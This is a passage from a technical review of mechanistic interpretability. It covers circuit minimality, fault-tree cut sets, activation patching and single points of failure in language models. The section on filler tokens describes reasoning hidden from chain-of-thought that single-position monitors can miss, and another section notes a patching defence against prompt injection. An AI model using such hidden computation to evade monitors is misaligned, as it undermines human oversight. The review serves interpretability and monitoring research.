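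This affects how researchers judge circuits. They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's full performance by itself, and Chen and colleagues call it complete if removing it from the model destroys that performance. In the toy example, the smallest faithful circuit is A1, A2 and either A3 or A4, which is a path set for the full 2. The smallest complete circuit is A3, A4 and either A1 or A2, which is a cut set for anything above zero. A program that optimises for one criterion will therefore leave out components needed for the other.

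The same thing happens with a plain sum. Suppose four heads, a, b, c and d, add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to a logit difference, for a total of 8. If the behaviour needs a total above 3, removing one head doesn't stop it, because even without head a the total is 5. If it needs a total above 5, removing head a stops it.

| The behaviour needs a total above | Minimal cut sets | Single points of failure |
|---|---|---|
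| 0 | {a, b, c, d} | None |
| 3 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c, d} | None |
| 5 | {a}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {c, d} | a |
| 7 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | a, b, c, d |

An ADDER gate therefore acts like an OR gate when the threshold is low and like an AND gate when it is high. Zero is a natural threshold for the Mary and John task because the model's preference switches to the other name there, but many behaviours have no natural threshold. A low threshold would be safer for blocking a behaviour because it requires removing nearly everything that supports the behaviour. A high threshold makes single points of failure look common, but blocking one of them may only weaken the behaviour.

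### Four grades of minimality

Once a researcher has fixed the threshold, they still need to know when a circuit has no superfluous parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network of six components. The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The components compute $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $v_6 = 0$, where ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its components is also $x_2$ for every input.

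A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one member whose removal breaks it. The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} qualifies because it fails without v1, even though the other four members do nothing useful.

A circuit is locally minimal if removing any one member breaks it. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} passes this test because v2 and v3 cancel each other, so removing only one of them breaks the circuit. But removing both leaves v1, which works by itself.

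A circuit is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is faithful, and {v2, v4} is an example. Subset-minimal circuits are exactly the minimal path sets. A circuit is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer members. Here, that circuit is {v1}.

Removing components one at a time until any further removal does damage shows only that the circuit is locally minimal. It could still contain a pair like v2 and v3 that can be removed together, because adding a component to a working circuit may break it, as when {v1} works but {v1, v2} doesn't. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components never turns a pass into a fail. They prove that with a monotonic test, checking each component once and dropping it if the circuit works without it always produces a subset-minimal circuit.

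### Blocking sets

The fault-tree relationship between cut sets and path sets also carries over to neural networks if the test is monotonic. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components of which every faithful circuit includes at least one. This is a cut set, with "the circuit matches the model" in place of "the system works". They prove that the smallest set containing a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit, and that the smallest set containing a member of every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set.

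They turn this into a search that starts from the cut sets. In the four-site example from the fault-tree section, site A supplies a fact, heads H1 and H2 each copy it, and site W uses it. The program would proceed like this:

1. It removes each site by itself. Removing A or W breaks the model, so {A} and {W} are blocking sets.
2. It looks for the smallest set that includes a member of both, which is {A, W}, and tests that set as a circuit. The test fails because both heads are missing.
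3. It removes pairs, skipping any that contain a known blocking set. Only {H1, H2} is left, and removing it breaks the model.
4. The smallest sets that hit all three blocking sets are {A, H1, W} and {A, H2, W}. It tests one of them, which passes.

Five removals and two circuit tests are enough to find all the minimal cut sets and one of the smallest circuits. The search is useful even if it stops early, because after the second step the researcher already knows that no working circuit has fewer than two members.

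Hadad and colleagues tested their methods only on small image-recognition networks, for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and traffic signs. They searched only for blocking sets of at most three members. In some runs, the lower bound from the blocking sets equaled the size of the circuit they found by removing components one by one, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible.

Their test of faithfulness is much stricter than the usual one. The circuit has to match the model on every input within a continuous range, and for every combination of values that the other components could take. This makes the test monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after a component is added, because adding the component restores its real value, which the test has already covered. This guarantee requires the range to contain every mixture of possible values, including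 mixtures that no actual input would produce. A test with one fixed ablation value doesn't have this guarantee.

When Hadad and colleagues searched for handwritten-digit circuits by checking them on a sample of inputs, only 19% of the circuits they found were faithful across the whole range. Circuits certified by a verification program were all faithful and only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Across all four image tasks, circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful in only 33% to 63% of cases when the ablated components took other possible values. The researchers acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet check whether full-scale language models meet the condition of the theorem relating circuits to blocking sets.

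### When removing more brings the behaviour back

Language models probably do not meet the condition under ordinary ablation, because some of their components push against the right answer. Suppose components p, q and r contribute 4, 2 and −2 to a logit difference, and the behaviour needs a total above 3. With all three intact, the total is 4. Removing q lowers it to 2, so the behaviour stops. Removing r as well raises it back to 4, so the behaviour returns.

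A list of minimal cut sets can't describe this, because the system is noncoherent. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, describes an alternative for such systems, a list of prime implicants. An implicant is a combination of failed and working parts that guarantees the top event whatever the remaining parts do, and it is prime if it contains no unnecessary condition. With ¬ for "not", and each letter standing for the removal of that component, the example becomes:

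$$F = p \lor (q \land \lnot r)$$

The behaviour stops if p is missing, or if q is missing and r is still there. The prime implicants are {p} and {q, ¬r}. Blocking the behaviour at q relies on r staying active, so it would fail if the same intervention also weakened r, or on a prompt where r contributed nothing.

Testing only the members of one known circuit can now also miss single points of failure. Here p is a complete circuit by itself, with a total of 4. Testing only p would miss q, even though removing q from the full model stops the behaviour.

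Jahanian uses the example of a gas pipe with a valve that should shut off the gas if the pipe leaks. If the valve fails to close and something ignites the leaking gas, an explosion follows ({leak, valve fails, ignition}). If the valve does close, pressure builds up behind it, and an explosion follows if a relief valve then fails to open ({leak, valve works, relief valve fails}). A third prime implicant, {leak, relief valve fails, ignition}, causes an explosion whether or not the first valve closes.

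Engineers often simplify such cases by leaving out the condition that a part works, because parts work nearly all the time. If each failure in the gas example has a probability of 0.05, this shortcut gives an explosion probability of 0.00262 instead of the true 0.0025, which is close enough for many purposes. The shortcut is also safe for ablation experiments that remove one site at a time, because all the other sites do work. But if a researcher removes several sites together, the omitted condition may change the result, as it does for q and r.

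Besides negative contributions, a system can be noncoherent because its components change what they do after an ablation. *MinShap* (2026) assumes that a component with no effect in a small active network will not gain one in a larger network. It lists strong redundancy, non-linear interactions and reconfiguration after ablation as possible exceptions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for components that become important only after the researcher removes a given set of components.

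### How much computation the search takes

On a single prompt, finding every single point of failure takes one forward pass per site. This takes so little compute only because a forward pass has no loops. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, study circuits with loops, like those in animal brains, where signals can return to neurons they have already passed. In fruit flies, suppressing one pair of neurons eliminates certain feeding behaviours. Sharma and Srivastava call a set of neurons vital if it includes a member of every sub-circuit that can produce the behaviour. They prove that in circuits with loops, finding even the vital sets with a single member is PSPACE-hard, which puts it among problems computer scientists consider extremely difficult. This is because even working out whether the output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-hard.

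In networks without loops, the difficulty begins with larger sets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multilayer perceptrons, the networks used in a transformer's MLP layers, with single neurons as the parts. One problem is to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. Another is to decide whether removing at most a given number of neurons can change that output. Both are NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs belongs to a class thought to be harder still.

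Adolfi and colleagues also define a necessary circuit, a set of neurons that includes a member of every sufficient circuit. Finding the smallest one is at least as hard as the hitting-set problem, which is to find the smallest set that shares a member with each of several given sets. Their construction would turn the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d} into a network with one neuron for each letter and, in the layer above, one neuron for each set. A set neuron fires only if all its letter neurons fire, and the output neuron fires if any set neuron does. Leaving aside the input and output neurons, which every circuit shares, each minimal sufficient circuit is one set neuron together with its letter neurons. The smallest necessary circuits therefore have two members, such as b and c, which also solve the original hitting-set problem. A fast method for finding the smallest necessary circuit would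 thus solve any hitting-set problem quickly, and the hitting-set problem is NP-hard.

That network has only four layers, so limiting the depth doesn't make the problem easy. Accepting a set close to the smallest doesn't help either, under any of the five definitions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues consider. Looking only for small cut sets makes the search easier, but the results make it unlikely that any method can avoid a steep growth in the number of tests as the sets get larger.

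These are worst-case results, and a trained model might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They add that researchers could translate the single-input problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers already exist. The results apply most directly to searches over neurons. A search over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small involves far fewer parts, but still far too many to test every combination.

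Some easier problems still take little computation, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. The researcher puts the components in any order and removes the first, then the first two, and so on, which gives a series of smaller and smaller networks. The intact network works and the empty one doesn't, so somewhere in the series a working network is followed by a broken one. Binary search finds such a place in about eight tests for 144 heads. The result is a working circuit and one component whose removal breaks it.

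That component is not necessarily a single point of failure in the full model. If the search order in the four-site example begins with H1 and H2, the search returns the circuit {A, H2, W}, and H2 is the breaking point only because H1 has already been removed. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that programs such as ACDC often give interesting results because they are good at solving this easier problem, which would also explain why the circuits they find tend to contain unnecessary parts.

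Finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another also takes little compute, because it requires only running the model on both sets and comparing the activations. Such neurons are close to what someone building a detector wants. So it is much easier to find a site with a readable signal than to prove that the behaviour must pass through it.

The third option that needs little compute is to test every combination of removals within a small group of candidates. Adolfi and colleagues show that the time needed to check whether a behaviour survives all of these removals grows exponentially with the size of the group, but not with the size of the network. With ten candidate heads, perhaps those with the highest denoising scores, there are 1,023 combinations to remove, and each takes one forward pass per prompt. Testing them all would reveal every cut set within the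 group, along with any case in which removing more heads restores the behaviour.

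## Patching by token position: where information converges

Whole cells of the grid are convenient candidates because there are few enough to patch every one. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model has only 320. When two prompts differ in a single token, patching each cell in turn shows which route the difference takes from that token's column to the last column, and whether a single cell ever carries all of it along the way.

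### Causal tracing of factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored the original vector at one token position and layer at a time.

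Restoring cells near the top of the last column raised the probability again, as expected. Surprisingly, so did restoring an early site in the column of the subject's last token. Restoring the cell at layer 15 of that column brought back 8.7 points, just under half of what the noise had removed.

Most of the effect at the early site comes from MLP layers. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP outputs in that column at their noisy values before restoring a cell. The lowest cells then lost their effect, while higher cells kept most of theirs. This fits the paper's explanation that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject, and attention heads later copy the result to the last token.

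These results show partial sufficiency. Causal tracing doesn't damage the early site in an otherwise clean run, so it can't show that the model needs the site. The MLP peak also depends on using noise to corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak almost disappeared when they replaced words instead.

Later studies found the same two sites in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in four models, including two that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both in every language model it tested. It also tested LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, and found only the late site when the subject was a picture instead of a name, even though the underlying language model uses the early site for text. A detector at the early site could therefore miss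 a fact that the model recalls from a picture.

### Why a complete swap is stronger evidence than a restoration

When a cell is restored, the noise has already damaged every other route, so that one clean cell may be enough to recover the output even if the model normally has several routes that work. This is why heads H1 and H2 in the four-site example both get perfect denoising scores, though the model can do without either one.

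A swap starts from two prompts that the model answers correctly. The researcher copies one cell from the source run into the target run, where every other cell still holds its information about the target. If the model now gives the source's answer, the copied cell has overridden all the others. Swapping site A would change the answer every time, but swapping H1 would leave site W with one copy of each fact, so the answer wouldn't reliably change.

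A complete swap also tests necessity. We can write a row of the grid as $(c, r)$, where $c$ is one cell and $r$ is all the others. Copying $c$ from prompt 1 into prompt 2 produces the row $(c_1, r_2)$. Copying everything except $c$ from prompt 2 into prompt 1 produces the same row. If the model gives prompt 1's answer in every such case, the cell is enough to determine the answer, and changing all the other cells makes no difference.

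A swap replaces the cell's value with another normal value, so a complete swap shows only that the cell is a single point of failure for changing the answer. Erasing the cell might still leave the model able to give the right answer, because later layers might recover it from other columns that they would otherwise ignore.

### Facts move from the subject to the last token

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied vectors from one prompt into another in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked for the capitals of France and Japan. Copying the vector at "Japan" into the prompt about France made the model answer "Tokyo". Across eight kinds of prompt, including plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols, copying the vector at the word being asked about worked 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers. Copying the last token's vector at the same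 layers worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the results reversed, with 88% to 97% success at the last token and 2% to 4% at the word being asked about.

In the lowest layers, such a swap is little different from typing another country's name, so the useful measurement is how far up the layers it keeps working. In all four models, the country's own column still determined the answer more than halfway up, so any copies of the country information in other columns by then were not enough to preserve the original answer.

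The last token receives the kind of fact requested, such as a language or a capital, much earlier than it receives information about the country. Agarwal copied the last token's vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. In middle layers, the model tended to answer "French", applying the source prompt's question to the target prompt's country. In late layers, it tended to answer "Japanese", the source prompt's full answer. At the best middle layer for each model, a version of this test transferred the question alone in 79% to 86% of cases and the full answer in at most 11%.

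A middle row therefore has two cells that each control part of the answer. Changing the country's cell changes which country the answer is about, and changing the last cell changes whether the model names a capital or a language. This is strong evidence that each cell is both sufficient and necessary for its part of the answer, at least under swaps.

### Requests reach the last token before answers do

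In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) found the same order in tasks where the answer is in the prompt. They tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of tasks, including story questions, translation and code. Each prompt combined a context, such as a story, with a request, such as "What is the city of the story?". They copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another with a different context and usually a different request.

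In Pythia-2.8b, the swap had no effect below layer 13. Swapping at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source's request using the target's story. If the source asked for the city and the target asked for the main character, the model named the city in the target's story, as accurately as when asked for it normally. Swapping at layer 27 or above made the model give the source's answer.

They call the middle result request-patching. It worked in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs they studied, meaning that the redirected answer kept at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a right answer. That count uses the best layer for each pair, so it doesn't show that one fixed layer would work for all tasks. On questions about a story, the swap worked across a range of layers between about 40% and 80% of the way up the model. It also worked when the question came before the story in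 one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector must represent the question's meaning and not just its position.

The model ignored the original request, even though it was still present in the target's earlier columns. The last cell therefore controls which question the model answers, but the answer still depends on the story in the other columns. The same swap can reduce the effect of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in the context) by overwriting the request with one from a trusted prompt.

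Variengien and Winsor found no such bottleneck among individual heads. In Pythia-2.8b, different heads retrieved the answer depending on details such as the city's name, and one head contributed when the city was Cusco but not for other cities. A cell can therefore be a reliable single point of failure even if no individual head that reads from or writes to it is one.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced a similar sequence in a model that answers questions about images. Patching changed the answer at only two text tokens, the name of a shape and a later colon. Up to layer 15, patching the shape word transferred the source's request. An intermediate result, called a pointer in the study, then appeared at the shape word around layer 20 and at the colon from layer 23. Patching transferred the pointer in 79% of cases at the colon (layer 24) but in 36% at the shape word, so the shape word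 at layer 20 is at best a weak bottleneck. From layer 30, patching the colon copied the source's answer.

### The All-for-One study of arithmetic

Swaps show which cell has control but not how the information reached it. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied that by cutting the connections between tokens. Their main task was to have Llama-3-8B complete sums of the form A + B + C in a single token, with each number between 0 and 100. They removed connections in three steps, counting the model's 32 layers from zero:

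1. They stopped tokens from sharing information in the early layers. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps the token and the type of task but removes the other numbers. The model still worked when they did this for the first 15 layers, and failed at 16.
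2. In the remaining layers, they let only the last token read the others. Every other token could read only itself and the marker that starts the prompt. Performance didn't fall.
3. They shortened the stretch in which the last token could read the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough. After that, the last token finished the sum alone.

They measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's right answers that the reduced model also got right. They applied the same reduction to other operations and to a later model, Llama-3.1-8B.

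| Operation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The reduced version may score worst on problems of the form A − B + C because Llama-3-8B itself solves only 30% of them and may have no consistent method to preserve. This doesn't explain the low score on multiplication, where the full model solves 94% of problems. For multiplication, the full model presumably also uses connections that the reduced version lacks.

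The reduced model is a path set for addition. To test whether the full model needs the same connections, Mamidanna and colleagues stopped its last token from reading the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every operation, and blocking layer 16 reduced it on all but two. Blocking layer 13 also reduced performance on A − B + C and A − B − C, even though the reduced model solves A − B − C almost perfectly without exchanging information at that layer. So a connection can matter in the full model and still be missing from a path set that works, like q in the noncoherent example with p, q and r.

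In layers 15 and 16, a few heads carry most of the information. With 59 of the 64 heads removed, the reduced model still got 95.5% of the A + B + C problems right. Three of the five remaining heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

The result depends heavily on the form of the prompt. The reduced version kept all of the model's right answers for "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% when the same addition was a word problem about cookies and 0.1% when it was a line of Python. The full model solves nearly all of the problems in both of those forms. The test used the layers chosen for plain sums, so the information in word problems might still converge on the last token, but over more layers or in later ones.

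The result also depends on the method and the model. Four other ways of keeping tokens apart in the early layers, such as running each token through the model in isolation, gave a faithfulness of zero. In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the last token needed seven or eight layers to get information from the other tokens, and the reduced versions kept only 44% to 79% of the right answers.

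### When the last token takes over in Llama

Complete swaps have since confirmed the timing. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B sums of two numbers with up to three digits each and copied vectors between prompts that the model answered correctly. Copying the last token's vector never transferred the source prompt's answer up to layer 16, but always did from layer 17 onwards. Copying all the other tokens' vectors transferred the answer about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards, as expected from the argument about mixed rows.

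Yan counts layers from one, so the output of layer 17 comes immediately after the two layers in which Mamidanna and colleagues had to let the last token read. A second test removed attention from a chosen layer upwards. Removing it from layer 18 left at least 99.9% of the answers right, while removing it from layer 17 left almost none. (One passage in the paper puts this limit a layer lower, but that would contradict the swaps.)

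This is the clearest single point of failure in any of these studies. From layer 17 on, the last cell is sufficient and necessary for the sum under swaps, and the model can finish without reading any other column. But a cell may fully control the answer before the answer can be read from it. Mamidanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a vector from a lower layer to see which words it makes most likely. The right answer rarely appeared among the top three words until about layer 24.

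A trained search can find it earlier. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They searched the last token's 4,096-dimensional vector for directions they could swap to change one part of the problem. They allowed up to 8 directions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and plain sums.

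The number of months to add reached the last token at layer 15. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the directions for either input changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the result worked almost every time. The model had combined the two inputs in a single MLP layer at a single token, using 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer.

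These 28 neurons are a much narrower site than a cell, but the model uses them to add weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers as well as months. In a question about months, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Disabling these neurons to stop the model from counting months would probably damage its ordinary addition too.

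The last token can also fetch an intermediate result from one earlier position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used lists of numbers in which the steps from one number to the next repeat after a while. To continue a list, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number. The researchers patched single positions from such a list into one that repeated the number 100, and also gave the last token the queries that determine what its heads look for. The number that had followed the matching earlier step stood out, because patching it from about layer 14 made the model add the stored step to 100. This is evidence of sufficiency but not necessity, and it comes from 100 examples that the model had answered perfectly.

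### Recall in two steps

Answering a question that requires two facts might involve two bottlenecks. *MicroLens* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A tool similar to the logit lens could read "Texas" at the Dallas token from about layer 7. Replacing the Texas signal at that token with the California signal made the model answer "Sacramento". "Texas" reached the last token around layer 23, and "Austin" appeared there three layers later.

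After information about the state had reached the last token, copying that token's whole vector from another prompt changed the answer. Replacing only the signal for Texas did not, even though it was readable there. The readable signal therefore did not control the answer at the last token, so a detector could have used it, but editing it would not have corrected the answer.

The model can thus do part of the computation for a factual question at earlier tokens, before the last token uses the results. Llama handles addition differently. A + B + C also has two steps, but Mamidanna and colleagues found that the model doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier token. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the intermediate fact again becomes readable at an earlier token, this time the one that states the first relation, before the final answer begins to form at the token for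 the second relation.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the idea that models resolve one fact after another from lower to higher layers. It proposes that a model recalls facts for several steps early on, with some probability of success, and later picks out the answer. When models answered incorrectly, the facts for later steps were readable less often at both the subject and the last token. If this account is right, stopping the model at the first intermediate fact might not keep it from reaching the answer.

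### Punctuation that summarises a sentence

A full stop comes after everything in its sentence, so the model could store the sentence's content there for later tokens to use. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this on short reasoning problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?". They retrained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown. Working one layer at a time, they set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero to test whether the model needs them. They also zeroed every other token's vector to test whether the punctuation alone is enough.

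Punctuation passed both tests in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in the DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result may partly reflect the last-token bottleneck, because the question mark comes last in the example prompts. In the last five layers, the question mark passed both tests without the full stops.

Zeroing so many vectors also had a strange effect at layer 4. GPT-2 did well when the researchers kept only the question mark, but badly when they removed only the full stops. The more of the other tokens they restored, the worse it did. Restoring working parts made the system fail, which means it is noncoherent under this ablation. Passing both tests therefore doesn't identify a cut set as cleanly as it would in an ordinary fault tree.

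Swapping activations between prompts avoids that problem. Chauhan and colleagues copied the activation at the first full stop from a different prompt, then asked a question whose answer appeared only in that source prompt's first sentence. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the source prompt about 60% of the time when they patched layer 4, but only about 20% of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, and it was negligible in Gemma. In some models, then, full stops carry some of a sentence's content for a short stretch of layers. Some studies of lying suggest that the fixed tokens a chat format adds around each message may collect information in a similar way.

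### Filler tokens spread the work out

In all these tasks, the model has to answer immediately after the question. Researchers can instead insert filler tokens, such as dots or a fixed list of animals, between the question and the answer. These tokens carry no information about the question, but each adds a column in which the model can compute. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 46% to 57%, without any written reasoning.

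They looked for the source of such gains in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. On a task of counting variables in code, 100 tokens of animal names helped a lot and 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers helped little. They patched vectors from the run with animal names into the run with Fibonacci numbers. Patching a single position recovered none of the difference between the runs. Patching the whole span recovered over 90% of it up to layer 30, 40% at layer 60 and none from layer 70 onward.

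Part of this is unsurprising, because patching the whole span in the lowest layers is almost the same as typing the animal names, and one animal in a list of numbers would be unlikely to help. The experiment compares two kinds of filler for the same question, so it locates what makes one filler better but not where the model stores its count. The drop in the upper layers is more informative, because it suggests that the relevant information has moved from the filler to the answer position by about three-quarters of the way up.

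Probes gave similar results. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the right answer (chance accuracy was 20%). A probe on a single filler position found nothing useful. When they averaged the vectors over the whole span, accuracy reached 70% with animals as filler, compared with 56% without filler at the same layer. But the model doesn't always use the filler positions for hidden computation on the question. On multiplication without worked examples, using counting tokens as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it.

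Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ran the more direct test, a swap between different questions, in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and added 100 dots. They then replaced what the model had stored at the dots with what it had stored there for a second question, which had the same number to add but a different fact. On average, the second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. On systems of equations, it did so 6.4% of the time. The dots affect the answer, but even together they are not a cut set, presumably because the model can still read the question directly.

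The information was concentrated at some of the filler positions. When the model had to add two facts after 50 dots, swapping 12 of the 53 filler positions produced, for one of the facts, 93% of the change in rank that came from swapping all 53. The other 41 had little effect. A monitor on one position could easily miss such a computation, so Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position in the upper half of the model and added up the scores. For one-fact questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the hidden fact was among the top two numbers in 85% of cases. With two facts, both were among the top two in only 35%.

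Without filler tokens, the model worked through the same systems of equations at the answer position alone, with the intermediate values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, it spread the intermediate values across the dots. So information may converge on one cell partly because the model has nowhere else to compute.

### How far the pattern extends

When a model answers a short question immediately with one word, the information it needs usually moves to the last token between halfway and 90% of the way through the model's layers. The table lists the layers at which the last token starts to determine the answer.

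| What reaches the last token | Model | Layer | Share of depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a sum | Llama-3-8B | 17 of 32 | 53% | Yan |
| Country, verb or other subject | Llama-3-8B | 20–22 of 32 | 63–69% | Agarwal |
| Country, verb or other subject | Llama-3.2-3B | 18–20 of 28 | 64–71% | Agarwal |
| Country, verb or other subject | Phi-2 | 24–26 of 32 | 75–81% | Agarwal |
| Country, verb or other subject | Qwen2.5-3B | 32 of 36 | 89% | Agarwal |
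| State, in a two-step question | Gemma-3-4B | 23–25 of 34 | 68–74% | *MicroLens* |

Even within one model, Llama-3-8B, the answer starts to depend mainly on the last token's position several layers earlier for sums than for facts, so a monitor at one fixed layer of that position would be too early for some tasks. In earlier layers, the best-supported bottleneck for facts is the position of the subject. Punctuation is a bottleneck only in some models, and filler tokens spread the computation over many positions.

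Studying one-word answers may also make convergence look more general than it is. The information has to reach the final layer at the last token position to produce the answer, so these studies could only discover how early it gets there. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows that the number of outputs matters a lot in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Restoring one of 265 tokens recovered the whole effect on a single prediction, but no single token recovered much of the effect averaged over 64 predictions.

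A chatbot's reply may have hundreds of tokens, and the model produces each one from a new last column, which can attend to the prompt again. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down. An engineer might have to intervene in every new column to block a behaviour that can begin anywhere in a long reply, and none of these swaps tests whether that would work.

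## Removing one component at a time: how few parts a prediction needs

Even a single cell is a large site, because many components write to it. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 46,080 components add to each column, counting every neuron and each of the 64 output channels of every attention head. A narrower bottleneck would be one or a few of those components. Researchers look for one by removing components and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

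### Counting contributions with their signs

Published counts of the components behind a single behaviour run to thousands or tens of thousands. Mark Oskin argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that these numbers result from a poor way of counting.

Each component raises or lowers the logit of the predicted token, and most of these contributions cancel. Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to a logit, a thousand others add 0.1 each, and another thousand subtract 0.1 each. The net total is 10, and the first two components account for all of it. Without their signs, the contributions add up to 210, and it takes 1,792 components to reach 90% of that.

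| The components must reach 90% of | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's main model |
|---|---|---|
| The net total | 2 | 53 |
| The total of the positive contributions | 892 | 11,974 |
| The total of all contributions, ignoring signs | 1,792 | 23,971 |

The last column gives medians over 115 predictions in which the model gave the predicted token a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin trained this model from scratch using the GPT-2 small design. The contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net total.

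The signed count also has a weakness, because it can leave out components that matter as a group. In the example, it leaves out the thousand small positive contributions, but removing them all would lower the logit by 100. A count of 53 means that a few dozen components are enough to account for the result, but only removing components can show what the model needs. Oskin removed the components with the highest contributions and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing random ones never changed more than 5% of predictions.

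### Thirteen components that matter as a group

Oskin removed the top contributor to a prediction, then the top two, and so on until the answer changed. The median number removed was 13, though for some predictions no number was enough. When the answer does change, the removed components form a cut set for that prediction, but they need not each be a single point of failure. As in the earlier example of four heads that each add to a logit difference, the right word's lead may be large enough that the answer changes only when several components are removed together.

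Some predictions have a single point of failure. Oskin traces a sentence about football that breaks off after "When everything is going well then you just", which the model continues with "have". He found 18 components that together are enough to produce this word at that position, but only one of them changes the answer when removed from the intact model. It is an attention channel near the bottom of the model. It drives a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which drives a neuron in the last layer that promotes "have" above every other word. The channel hardly promotes "have" directly, so it scores near zero when components are ranked by direct contribution. Oskin acknowledges that the ranking misses components that act only through others.

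### Eight components that are enough

The opposite test keeps a few components at the last position, sets all the others there to zero, and recalculates the outputs of the kept components from what remains. Oskin searched for sets that still produced the same token. The search starts with the components whose removal changes the answer. If they can't produce the token alone, it adds the components that supply their missing inputs, and then it removes any component the set doesn't need.

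The median set had eight components. Eight components chosen at random never produced the right token, and the eight with the highest contributions did so for only 7% of predictions. Oskin left out the 12% of predictions that the model could make with every component at that position removed, because any set would have passed.

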